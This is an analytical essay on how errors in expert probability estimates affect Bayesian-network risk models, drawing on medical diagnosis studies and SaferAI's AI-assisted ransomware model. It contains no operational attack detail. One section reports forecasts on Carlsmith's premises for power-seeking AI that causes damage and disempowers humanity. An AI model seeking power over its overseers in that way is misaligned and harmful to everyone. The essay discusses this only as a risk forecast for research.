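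In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) studied a network that estimates how far cancer of the oesophagus has advanced, using data from 156 patients. They varied its 932 probabilities one at a time and calculated the "admissible deviation", which is how far a probability can move before the most likely stage changes. One of these probabilities was a 5% chance that a CT scan would show a tumour invading the tissue between the lungs when the tumour had not invaded any neighbouring organ. For one patient, lowering this figure by 0.2 percentage points changed the most likely stage and could have changed the treatment.

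Such a small change could alter which stage was most likely only because two stages were almost equally likely. The slopes that van der Gaag and Renooij report imply that the two probabilities differed by at most about half a percentage point. For another patient, a similar probability could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage. Whether a number needs to be precise therefore depends on the case as well as the network.

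Rounding creates a different danger. Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales. In one version, they kept the zeros that rounding produced. In another, they replaced each of these zeros with a tiny probability, such as 0.001:

| Values allowed after rounding | Share of probabilities rounded to zero | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
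|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Steps of 0.2 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

With steps of 0.1, false zeros caused almost all of the loss. A false zero is especially damaging because no amount of evidence can undo it. Suppose the patient whose five findings gave a probability of 99.7% also has a sixth finding, which appears in 4% of patients with the disease and 10% of others. The correct probability is then 99.2%. Rounding the 4% to zero reduces the probability of disease to zero. Using 0.001 instead of zero gives 77%, which is too low, but later evidence can still correct it.

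Onisko and Druzdzel call the remaining effect of rounding minimal. That is fair for intervals of 0.1 or 0.2, but using only values close to 0 and 1 still lost about a fifth of the correct diagnoses. In an AI risk model, entering zero for a step that an expert calls impossible removes the whole route to harm, so it is safer to ask the expert for a small upper limit on the step's probability.

### Three cardiologists and 200 infants

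Researchers who add noise to a network have to guess what experts' errors look like. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) measured these errors directly in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*. For each of 27 heart diseases in newborns, three children's heart specialists agreed on a range for the probability of every possible answer to 24 questions about the baby's condition. This required 999 independent judgements. The researchers then collected data on 200 babies whose doctors had telephoned a specialist hospital in London, and compared the midpoint of each range with what the doctors reported.

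| Disease and finding | Experts' range | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Underdeveloped left heart, with heart failure as the main problem | 90% to 95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Underdeveloped left heart, with grunting | 30% to 40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease, with a murmur but no symptoms as the main problem | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |

The estimates were good overall. For example, of 297 possible answers given probabilities between 41% and 50%, 131 (44%) were right. But the experts were too sure at the extremes. They gave a probability of zero to 3,210 possible answers. Only 74 of these (2.3%) were right, but each time a network containing those zeros would have ruled out the baby's true disease. The researchers propose treating every zero as a range from 0% to 4%.

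Part of the error may have arisen because the experts pictured what a specialist would find at the hospital, while the data recorded what the referring doctor described by telephone. These experts could draw on careful study of how babies with these diseases present, an advantage that experts on AI catastrophes lack. Spiegelhalter and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of acute abdominal pain, which criticised the use of doctors' estimates.

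The experts' ranges had a further use. Spiegelhalter and colleagues convert each range into an imaginary number of past patients:

n = m × (1 − m) ÷ h²

Here m is the midpoint and h is half the width of the range. The range of 30% to 40% for grunting gives 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.05², or 91 imaginary patients, of whom about 32 grunted. Adding the 19 real cases, of whom 7 grunted, gives 39 out of 110, or 35.5%. If the experts had answered 10% to 60%, their opinion would have counted as only about four patients, so the real cases would have outweighed it. A wide range therefore lets the network learn faster, but an answer of exactly zero can prevent it from learning.

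### From diagnosis to prediction

These medical studies show that a network with imprecise probabilities can still pick the right diagnosis when evidence is plentiful, the errors are moderate and no probability is wrongly set to zero. An AI risk model seldom has plentiful evidence. In the oesophagus study, patients had an average of about 15 recorded findings each. A modeller estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack may have only a few benchmark scores, and those often measure overlapping skills. If five scores all reflect the same ability, they amount to one finding. In the example with a 1% prior, the correct probability would then be 7.5%, but treating the scores as independent would give 99.7%. The 1996 tests couldn't expose this mistake because the artificial patients came from a network with the same independence assumptions.

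Doctors also learn the outcome, so their probabilities can be corrected. Data on 200 babies revealed the cardiologists' false zeros, but this kind of correction would be extremely slow for a rare catastrophe. Suppose experts put its annual probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. By Spiegelhalter and colleagues' formula, their opinion counts as 396 imaginary years of data. Ten real years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate only from 1% to 0.975%, even if the true probability were 0.1%.

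As with the hospital network, the most important difference is between diagnosing and forecasting. In a diagnosis, errors cancel out if they change the probability of a finding by the same factor for every possible cause. Suppose experts say that a finding appears in 40% of patients with a disease and 5% of others, when the true figures are 80% and 10%. Either way, the finding is 8 times as likely in patients with the disease, so the diagnosis doesn't change. But using the same estimates to predict how many patients will show the finding would give half the right number, and AI risk models need predictions of this kind.

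For the same reason, overconfidence may do little harm in a diagnosis but be dangerous in a forecast. If an expert gives a rare step in an attack a probability of 1% instead of 5%, the predicted risk falls to a fifth of its true value. Omissions also affect the two differently. A diagnostic network that omits a disease may still rank the others correctly, but a forecast that omits a route to catastrophe excludes all the risk from that route, however likely it is.

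The medical results apply more directly to investigating an incident than to forecasting one. Investigators asking whether attackers used an AI system may have server logs, malicious code and messages to compare with several explanations. Rough probabilities could be enough to identify the best explanation if the pieces of evidence are reasonably independent, but they would not be enough to estimate how many such attacks will happen next year.

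## How errors grow along a chain of steps

A forecast of how often an attack will succeed multiplies the probabilities of the attack's steps, so the errors in those probabilities multiply too. The forecast's accuracy depends mostly on how many steps are uncertain and whether the errors are in the same direction.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose an attack has n steps with true probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the experts' estimates are wrong by factors of f₁ to fₙ. The estimate for the whole attack is then wrong by a factor of f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

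error in the log of the total = ln f₁ + ln f₂ + … + ln fₙ

An expert who doubles a probability contributes +0.69 to the sum, and one who halves it contributes −0.69. Let s be the standard deviation of the error at one step, and r the correlation between the errors at any two steps. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all the terms. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², which gives

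variance of the total error = ns² + n(n − 1)rs²

For six steps of 20% each, the true probability of the whole attack is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2, s is ln 2 and the total error is as follows:

| Correlation between steps (r) | Variance | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6s² | 2^√6, a factor of about 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 21s² | 2^√21, a factor of about 24 |
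| 1 | 36s² | 2⁶, a factor of 64 |

If the errors are independent, the estimate would typically fall between 1 in 85,000 and 1 in 2,900. It is 1 in a million if the experts halve every probability and 1 in 244 if they double every one.

If a panel's average estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5 at each of the six steps, its total is too low by a factor of about 11. That error is larger than a single expert would typically make if their estimates were off by a factor of 2 at each step but the errors were independent from step to step.

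One bad estimate can also account for most of the total error. If five steps are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the sixth by a factor of 10, and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by a factor of about 12. Perfect estimates for the other five steps would only reduce this to 10. Reducing the sixth step's error to a factor of 3 would reduce the total error to a factor of about 4.

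### When success at one step makes the next more likely

As the hospital example showed, even perfect estimates for every step can give a wrong total if the modeller multiplies them as though the steps were independent. Suppose that a quarter of attackers have an AI system that helps at all six steps. They succeed at each step with a probability of 50%, while the other attackers succeed with a probability of 10%. The average at each step is still 20%, but the probability of completing the attack is

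0.25 × 0.5⁶ + 0.75 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0039, or about 1 in 256.

Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 15,600, which is 61 times too low. The experts' numbers are right here, but the modeller has combined them wrongly, so a better model structure would fix the result. Correlated errors, such as experts underestimating every step, could cause a gap of the same size, but no change to the structure would correct them.

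Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to be common, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. They consider the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified".

A modeller can avoid the assumption by asking about each step only for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. In the example, the correct answers would be:

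| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success among those who got this far | 20% | 35% | 46% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

These probabilities multiply to the right total, but the experts have to notice that nearly everyone who reaches the fourth step has the AI system. An expert who keeps picturing an average attacker will answer 20% at each step.

Another remedy is a copula, a mathematical function that links several probability distributions while leaving each one unchanged. Modellers use it when the experts' uncertainty about different steps is related. In a common version, the computer draws one random number for each step from normal distributions with chosen correlations. It then converts each number into a percentile and looks up the value at that percentile of that step's distribution. If the correlations are high, a simulation round that draws a high probability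 for one step will tend to draw high ones for the rest.

This affects the average result as well as its spread. Suppose experts think that the probability at each of the six steps is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If the computer picks the six values independently, the mean probability of a complete attack is 0.25⁶, or 1 in 4,096. If it always picks six low values or six high ones, the mean is

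(0.1⁶ + 0.4⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 490.

The expected loss is therefore about eight times higher with perfect correlation than with none, and the modeller has to judge where between the two the true value lies. Jackson and colleagues point out that a full set of correlations needs one number for each pair of parameters, which means 10 numbers for five parameters and 45 for ten. They warn that these extra numbers may be so uncertain that modelling the dependence defeats its purpose. Using a single shared variable requires fewer numbers. For the six-step attack, the modeller could ask for the success rate at each step with and without the AI system, and for the share of attackers who have it. That takes 13 numbers, compared with 21 for six probabilities and 15 correlations.

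### Carrying ranges through a network

Modellers who don't trust any single number can give each probability in a Bayesian network a range, which makes it a credal network. For a yes-or-no variable, the expert might say only that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The calculation then produces a lower and an upper probability for the outcome, without assuming which values inside the ranges are more likely.

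*Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 1997) explains that the ranges can be combined in more than one way. A cautious modeller can allow every joint distribution that fits them, including distributions in which the steps depend on each other. If two steps are not connected in the network and each has a range of 0.1 to 0.4, the probability that both succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.4, because the two might never succeed together or might always do so. A modeller who keeps the network's independence assumptions multiplies the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, and gets 0.01 to 0.16. Comparing the two results shows how much of the apparent precision comes from assuming independence. If the range for the later step refers only to attackers who passed the earlier one, both methods give 0.01 to 0.16.

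Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for all six steps gives 1 in a million, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 244. If the limit is 1 in 100, the attack's probability is below it wherever the true values lie within the ranges, so the modeller can stop there. The result doesn't settle whether the probability is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. The upper end also requires every step to be at the top of its range at once, and a credal network doesn't measure how likely that is.

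Credal networks are also hard to compute. In a simple chain, setting every step to its lowest or highest value gives the extremes of the result. In a network with shared causes or observed evidence, the modeller may have to try many combinations of the ranges' endpoints. Six ranges have 64 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Cozman therefore developed faster approximate methods. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, found few practical applications of credal networks, including studies of landslides, maritime accidents and threats to nuclear plants from external hazards.

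Rohmer also reviews evidential networks, which let experts leave part of the probability unassigned. An expert might assign 0.8 to success and leave 0.2 undecided, so the probability of success is between 0.8 and 1. Misuri and colleagues compared evidential and credal networks by modelling a terrorist attack on a chemical storage plant. Both gave the same results when carrying uncertainty through the model, but modellers could build the evidential network with ordinary software.

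### Changing one number at a time

Ranges establish how wrong a result could be, but not which estimate deserves more work. One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis addresses this by varying a single probability while holding the others fixed. In a Bayesian network, the result always follows a curve of the form

f(x) = (ax + b) ÷ (cx + d)

where x is the probability being varied, and a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. Rohmer gives an example from a small cancer network. The patient has a raised level of calcium in the blood but is not in a coma, and the doctor wants the probability of a brain tumour. Let x be the probability that a patient with raised calcium but no tumour falls into a coma. The curve is then

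f(x) = 0.03 ÷ (1.03 − x)

Raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the probability of a tumour only from 3.6% to 4.8%, but raising x from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the probability from 13% to 38%. An error in x is therefore much more serious when x is near 1, where the absence of a coma becomes strong evidence of a tumour.

For a forecast without observed evidence, the curve is a straight line. In the six-step chain, doubling any one probability doubles the total, so all the steps look equally important. To tell them apart, the modeller has to vary each probability over its own plausible range. A step that could be wrong by a factor of 10 then changes the total more than one that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

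Varying one number at a time misses the effect of several being wrong together. If each step could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, this method gives totals between 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 7,800, but the full range is 1 in a million to 1 in 244. Varying every number at once avoids this problem and can measure how much of the variance in the result comes from each input. In the earlier example with one bad estimate, 87% of the variance in the logarithm of the total comes from that step.

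Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analyses as a partial substitute for checking a model against real outcomes. If large changes to an input barely affect the result, an error in that input matters less. If the same steps remain the most important when the experts' answers change, the model is at least consistent. But a consistent model can still leave out a route to harm, or feedback between its parts, and varying the numbers it already contains won't reveal the omission.

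### The case for asking about the total

Each of these problems would be smaller if experts estimated the total directly. In 2026, a commenter named Fabien recommended this to SaferAI, which developed the cyber risk models discussed earlier. He expected cybersecurity specialists who knew what an AI system could do to estimate its annual damage better as a whole than in parts for a modeller to multiply.

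His main reason was that the models leave out important reactions. More criminals will attack if attacks become profitable, and defenders will spend more if their losses grow. Governments or AI companies might also step in. In the hospital example, if AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the expected loss rises from $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year. If the higher profits also double the number of attempts, it rises to $9.6 million. If hospitals then respond with better backups that cut the harm per successful attack by three-quarters, it falls back to $2.4 million. Unlike a fixed formula, an expert judging the total can take all of these reactions into account.

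SaferAI's researchers replied that the specialists in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. Even then, the specialists often interpreted the same question differently. If asked for total damage, they might each picture a different attack, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the question. A single total also doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, and finding that out was one of the main reasons for building the models.

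The researchers added that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. Fabien considered this a poor argument. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the modeller's choice of formula hides that disagreement. The objection is strong, because a narrow spread in the inputs can then make the result look more certain than any of the experts would accept.

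Each side accepted part of the other's argument. Fabien wanted experts to explain their totals and saw value in better data on narrow questions, as long as experts used their judgement to weigh the data rather than applying a formula. SaferAI's researchers accepted that the benefit of narrower questions might be lost when a model combines the answers. They cited three works from 1988 to 1996 that support dividing questions up, but warned that these might not apply to their kind of model. They hoped to collect and compare both kinds of estimate, but lacked the time, and the money to pay enough specialists.

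### What the experiments support

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compared direct forecasts of what other people would do with forecasts broken into separate estimates. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain forecast whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition, all within 30 days. They first estimated each probability directly, then estimated the person's chance of success (C) and the lowest chance of success at which that person would still act (B).

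The researchers combined B and C using four rules. The example column is for someone who needs a 60% chance of success but has only 40%.

| Rule | Forecast that the person acts | Example | Accuracy compared with direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict choice | 100% if C is above B, 0% if it is below | 0% | Worse |
| Proportional choice | C ÷ (C + B) | 40% | Better |
| Logit choice | e^C ÷ (e^C + e^B) | 45% | Better |
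| Uncertain choice | Probability that C exceeds B, allowing for the forecaster's limited knowledge | Below 50% | Better |

The result favours dividing the question, but the successful rules also pull forecasts towards 50%. The logit rule can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. This limits confident mistakes by poor forecasters but also prevents good forecasters from being confident when they are right. Consistent with this, Gomez and colleagues found that combining the parts improved the worst forecasts and harmed the best. Moving the direct forecasts towards 50% might have helped just as much, but the researchers did not test this. The logit rule would also be useless for a rare catastrophe because it cannot give a probability below 27%.

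The forecasts were not very accurate. About half of those from each rule had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%. With only three events, one surprising outcome could have changed the result of the comparison.

Another result from the experiment fits Fabien's proposal better. After considering the parts, the participants made a second direct forecast. About 30% changed their answer, and those who did improved their Brier score by 0.05 on average. Thinking about the parts helped them even without a formula to combine their answers.

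Some automated forecasting systems now break a question into smaller ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five smaller questions, and other agents forecast the answers without knowing the main question. The first agent then uses these forecasts as additional information when it forecasts the answer to the main question.

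### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

Superforecasters have estimated both the steps and the total for a much less likely event. Joe Carlsmith had written a report that divides the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. He presents the superforecasters' answers, as of May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

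| Step | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of advanced AI | 80% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause at least $1 trillion in damage | 25% | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 5% | 40% |
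| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the figures above | 0.2% | 5% |
| Stated overall probability | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters' overall probability was five times the product of their median answers. One possible reason is the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people underestimate the overall probability of a long chain of steps. They may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or avoid probabilities close to 100%. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the overall probability is 74%. Forecasters who never go above 80% for any step would get at most 26%.

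Pooling the answers at each step before multiplying could also explain the gap, because it can distort medians as well as averages. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median is 20% for each step, so the product of the medians is 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Nobody knows the true probability of the catastrophe, so the comparison can't show whether 0.2% or 1% is closer to it.

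Dividing the question into steps showed where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. His total was five times theirs, yet they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps. They differed most on whether a costly failure would lead to human disempowerment, where his estimate was eight times theirs. The last step also depends partly on a moral judgement about what counts as an existential catastrophe, which he considered a reason not to defer to forecasters on it.

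### Listing more ways for something to happen

Listing many alternative routes to an outcome tends to raise its estimated probability, although a long chain of required steps may lower it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain the increase in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", even though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Spelling out what could happen instead of an event lowers the event's judged probability.

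The effect also occurs among people with relevant experience. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the chance that a lost person had left the search area. They gave a higher probability if they had first considered five ways this could have happened. In other experiments, however, mentioning an atypical example lowered the judged probability of the whole category.

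A modeller's list of routes can therefore change the answer. In the hospital example, attackers could get in with a stolen password (20%) or through a software flaw (12.5%), which gave a total of 30%. Suppose the modeller adds a bribed employee, an infected supplier and a stolen laptop, and experts give each of them 5% because that feels like a small number. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting in rises to

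1 − (0.8 × 0.875 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

The higher figure may be more accurate, because experts who consider only the obvious routes can overlook real ones. But if each extra route has a true probability of 0.1%, the longer list overstates the total risk by almost ten percentage points.

Tversky and Koehler found that this inconsistency was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. This supports asking experts how many of 100 attempts would succeed, as the IDEA protocol does. A modeller can also ask one group of experts about each route and another about the total. If the answers differ greatly, the wording may have influenced at least one of them.

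### Combining a direct estimate with a chain

How many steps a model should have depends on how accurate a direct estimate of the total would be. If six steps have independent errors of a factor of 2, the total is typically off by a factor of 5.5, which is better than a direct estimate that is off by a factor of 10. If the correlation between the step errors is 0.5, the total is typically off by a factor of 24, and the direct estimate is better. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were also sceptical of very detailed models, which can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

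If the chain estimate and the direct estimate have independent errors, combining them is better than choosing one. If the chain is typically off by a factor of 5.5 and the direct estimate by a factor of 10, the best weights on the logarithmic scale are about 65% for the chain and 35% for the direct estimate, and the combined estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3.9. The gain is smaller if the same experts provide both, since someone who exaggerates every step will probably exaggerate the total too. Choosing the weights also requires a rough idea of how large each error is, which nobody has yet measured for AI risk.

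Modellers could use laboratory trials to measure it. Before a trial like the one in which novices attempted virus-related tasks, organisers could ask one group of experts what share of people would complete all the core tasks. Another group would estimate, for each task, what share of those who completed the earlier tasks would complete it. The results would show which method was more accurate and whether the experts' errors at different steps were in the same direction. Repeating this over many trials would let modellers estimate s and r from data, at least for the technical steps. The trials would not test how criminals and defenders react to each other, and those reactions were Fabien's main reason for preferring a direct estimate.

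## A ransomware risk model built on expert estimates

SaferAI's ransomware model combines a long chain of steps with a panel's estimates of how AI changes each one. In the scenario, a criminal group of about ten skilled people breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees, steals data, encrypts the files and demands a ransom. This is the only one of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios in which human experts made all the estimates of AI's effect.

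### The scenario and its baseline

SaferAI sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past, distinct from one another and likely to become easier with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports as a headline result that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Because SaferAI had picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, this result doesn't carry over to cyberattacks in general.

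The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. SaferAI divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives, and included a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. It did not ask the experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This saves effort and loses little accuracy, because AI could multiply the success rate of such a step by at most 1.18.

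To count the groups in the baseline, which assumes no real help from AI, SaferAI began with about 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It assumed that 200 of them are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack businesses of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw:

200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

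SaferAI rounded this to 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40. Every fraction in the calculation is a coarse judgement. For the share that both steal and encrypt data, SaferAI found conflicting sources and chose 40% as the most directly usable figure. Another source reported data theft in 96% of ransomware cases, and using that figure would give 22 groups.

The estimate of the number of attempts is equally rough. SaferAI calculated 150 a year from the working time an attack takes, 350 from reported successes and 400 from the income a group needs to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. To get 350, it treated three or four successes a year as one person's record and multiplied by ten for the group. But several of the underlying counts are per affiliate, and an affiliate in the model is the whole group. If a group has three to six successes a year and one attempt in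 ten succeeds, it makes only 30 to 60 attempts, which is below SaferAI's lower limit of 75.

For the technical steps, the most likely baseline values are:

| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into the network | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Runs its own software | 50% | 2 times |
| Gains wider permissions | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Spreads to other machines | 65% | 1.5 times |
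| Encrypts the data | 80% | 1.25 times |

The five probabilities multiply to 11%, so ten groups making 200 attempts each would have about 220 technical successes a year. If 30% of victims pay an average of $100,000, as the scenario assumes, ransoms total about $6.6 million a year, not counting recovery costs.

This calculation uses only the most likely values. The ranges for the number of groups and the number of attempts extend much further above those values than below them, so the means are higher. Even if 1 and 40 were the extreme values for the number of groups, the mean under SaferAI's formula would be 13.5 instead of 10. The size of the ransom is even more uncertain, since the average payments in SaferAI's sources range from about $5,000 to $330,000.

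### Two benchmarks as risk indicators

SaferAI chose two cybersecurity benchmarks after examining more than 20. It was looking for credible, realistic benchmarks with automatic scoring, tasks it could rank by difficulty, and room for AI systems to improve. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and their difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. It has no comparable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a specialist to check part of the result.

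SaferAI assigned each factor in the risk model to one of the two benchmarks. Nine experts then saw five of that benchmark's tasks and estimated what the factor's value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one. They made their estimates in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. SaferAI reports that the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

Between rounds, the experts discussed obstacles that have little to do with technical skill. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is being accepted as one. Others doubted that groups would want to make many more attacks, since this could attract attention. Many found it hard to infer from technical tasks whether AI would make a victim more likely to pay.

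The experts' ranges were also of uneven quality. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. For each expert, SaferAI measured the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. The Monte Carlo calculation nevertheless uses every range as given.

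### Where a real AI system falls on the scale

To estimate the risk from existing AI, SaferAI had to decide which of the five tasks matched the best systems of October 2025. On Cybench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of 37 tasks. SaferAI counted five untested tasks as failures and assumed the system could solve the easiest 20 of all 42. The hardest of these 20 had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes. Among the tasks for which human experts had given estimates, the hardest within that limit had taken only 11 minutes. The late-2025 setting therefore represents a weaker system than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

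The BountyBench setting is less certain. The best system SaferAI knew of, from OpenAI, had solved five of the 47 ranked tasks, in places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from the easiest. SaferAI added up these places and looked for the run of easiest tasks with the nearest total that was no larger:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

SaferAI then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the system had solved only two of them. For the human estimates, SaferAI used a task ranked 13th in its text but 16th in its table of tasks. If the table is right, SaferAI's rule excludes this task, and the setting should drop to the task ranked third.

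An error of one task on a five-task scale can change the result a great deal. The experts expected a system that could solve only the easier tasks to give attackers little help getting into the network. They expected that help to rise sharply once the system could solve somewhat harder tasks, and to change little after that. The late-2025 results could therefore depend on whether SaferAI placed the system before or after the rise.

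### More damage and a wider spread

The experts' estimates imply more annual damage with late-2025 AI than at baseline, and still more with AI that saturates both benchmarks. Saturation here means solving the hardest task shown to the experts from each benchmark, which is the last of 47 on BountyBench but only the 38th of 42 on Cybench.

This order would hold even if the individual estimates were far off, since almost every expert raised the values as the tasks got harder. The size of the increase in damage, however, depends on the estimates themselves. The experts also saw all the tasks together, which SaferAI suspects encouraged them to give steadily rising answers, so the increase may partly reflect how SaferAI asked the questions.

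The model's estimates become more uncertain as the estimated damage grows. As the tasks became harder, the experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of groups, but not about probabilities. If AI raised the chance of completing all five technical steps from 11% to 100%, the expected loss would rise only 9.2-fold. A larger increase would have to come from more groups, more attempts, more victims who pay or greater damage per attack, which are the factors the experts agreed on least.

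The distribution of the total is also very uneven. When the model uses the human estimates, the mean lies above the middle half of the results. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (normal on a logarithmic scale), the top of that range must be at least six times the bottom, and the mean at least 2.5 times the median. A few very high estimates therefore account for much of the expected loss. SaferAI has published both means and medians, and a reader who confuses them could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

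BountyBench scores affect the estimated damage much more than Cybench scores do. SaferAI attributes this to the BountyBench tasks being harder and more realistic, which would give experts better evidence about real attacks. It also notes that the five BountyBench tasks may simply cover a wider range of difficulty. Another likely cause is that BountyBench determines two factors in this scenario that have no natural upper limit, the number of groups and the number of attempts. Swapping the benchmarks between factors would be a simple test of whether BountyBench is the better indicator.

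### The order of the bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step at which attackers often fail. SaferAI measures it with a step's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability of success, as a share of the total for all steps:

share of step t = −ln pₜ ÷ (−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ)

A step that always succeeds has a share of zero. With the most likely baseline values, running software accounts for 31% of the total for the five technical steps, getting in for 23%, spreading for 19%, gaining permissions for 16% and encryption for 10%.

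SaferAI reports that gaining permissions is a bigger bottleneck than spreading without AI, and that the order reverses with late-2025 AI. Yet the most likely baseline values already make spreading the bigger bottleneck, since its 65% is lower than the 70% for gaining permissions. SaferAI may have used the means of skewed ranges, which can differ from the most likely values by several percentage points. If so, using means instead of most likely values would be enough to change the order.

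Random errors could easily do the same. If the true chances are 70% and 65%, and each estimate typically has its odds wrong by a factor of 1.6, the estimates would put the two steps in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Noise of about this size barely affected the medical networks that Onisko and Druzdzel tested. For running software (50%) and encryption (80%), the same errors would reverse the order only about 2% of the time. A defender could rely on that comparison, but the first is too uncertain to justify moving money.

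SaferAI's finding that getting in becomes less of a bottleneck at saturation rests on a bigger change. This step is the second-largest bottleneck at baseline and with late-2025 AI, but the experts reasoned that an AI system able to solve the hardest BountyBench tasks could exploit the kind of flaw that lets attackers in. If the chance of success rises from 60% to 95%, the step's surprisal falls from 0.51 to 0.05. Errors of a few percentage points would not reverse that drop.

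### Sharing out the increase

SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide an increase in risk among its causes. The method introduces the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. In the hospital example, AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled the chance of getting in, which raised the expected loss from $0.4 million to $2.4 million. The extra attempts add $0.4 million if they are introduced first and $1.2 million if they are introduced second, so their Shapley value is $0.8 million. The higher chance of getting in accounts for the remaining $1.2 million of the $2 million increase.

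The ransomware model multiplies its factors, so SaferAI applies the method to the logarithm of the risk. A factor then adds the same amount in every order, and the calculation reduces to

contribution of a factor = ln (mean with AI ÷ mean at baseline)

In the hospital example, the extra attempts contribute ln 2 (39% of the total) and easier entry contributes ln 3 (61%). SaferAI divides each contribution by the sum of all the contributions' absolute values, so a factor that AI makes worse for attackers has a negative share.

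For late-2025 AI, SaferAI attributes most of the rise in the ransomware group's chance of success to gaining wider permissions and little to spreading through the network. At saturation, the contributions are more even. The late-2025 result is more fragile because it rests on small increases. For example, if AI raises the chance of gaining permissions from 70% to 77% and the chance of spreading from 65% to 67%, spreading accounts for 24% of the two steps' combined contribution. If the experts had estimated the chance of spreading with AI at 70% instead of 67%, that share would be 44%.

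The same change would barely matter at saturation. If the chances rose to 95% and 90%, spreading would get 52%, and raising its estimate by three points would only bring that to 54%. But the experts knew least about such capable systems, so their errors there may be much larger than three points.

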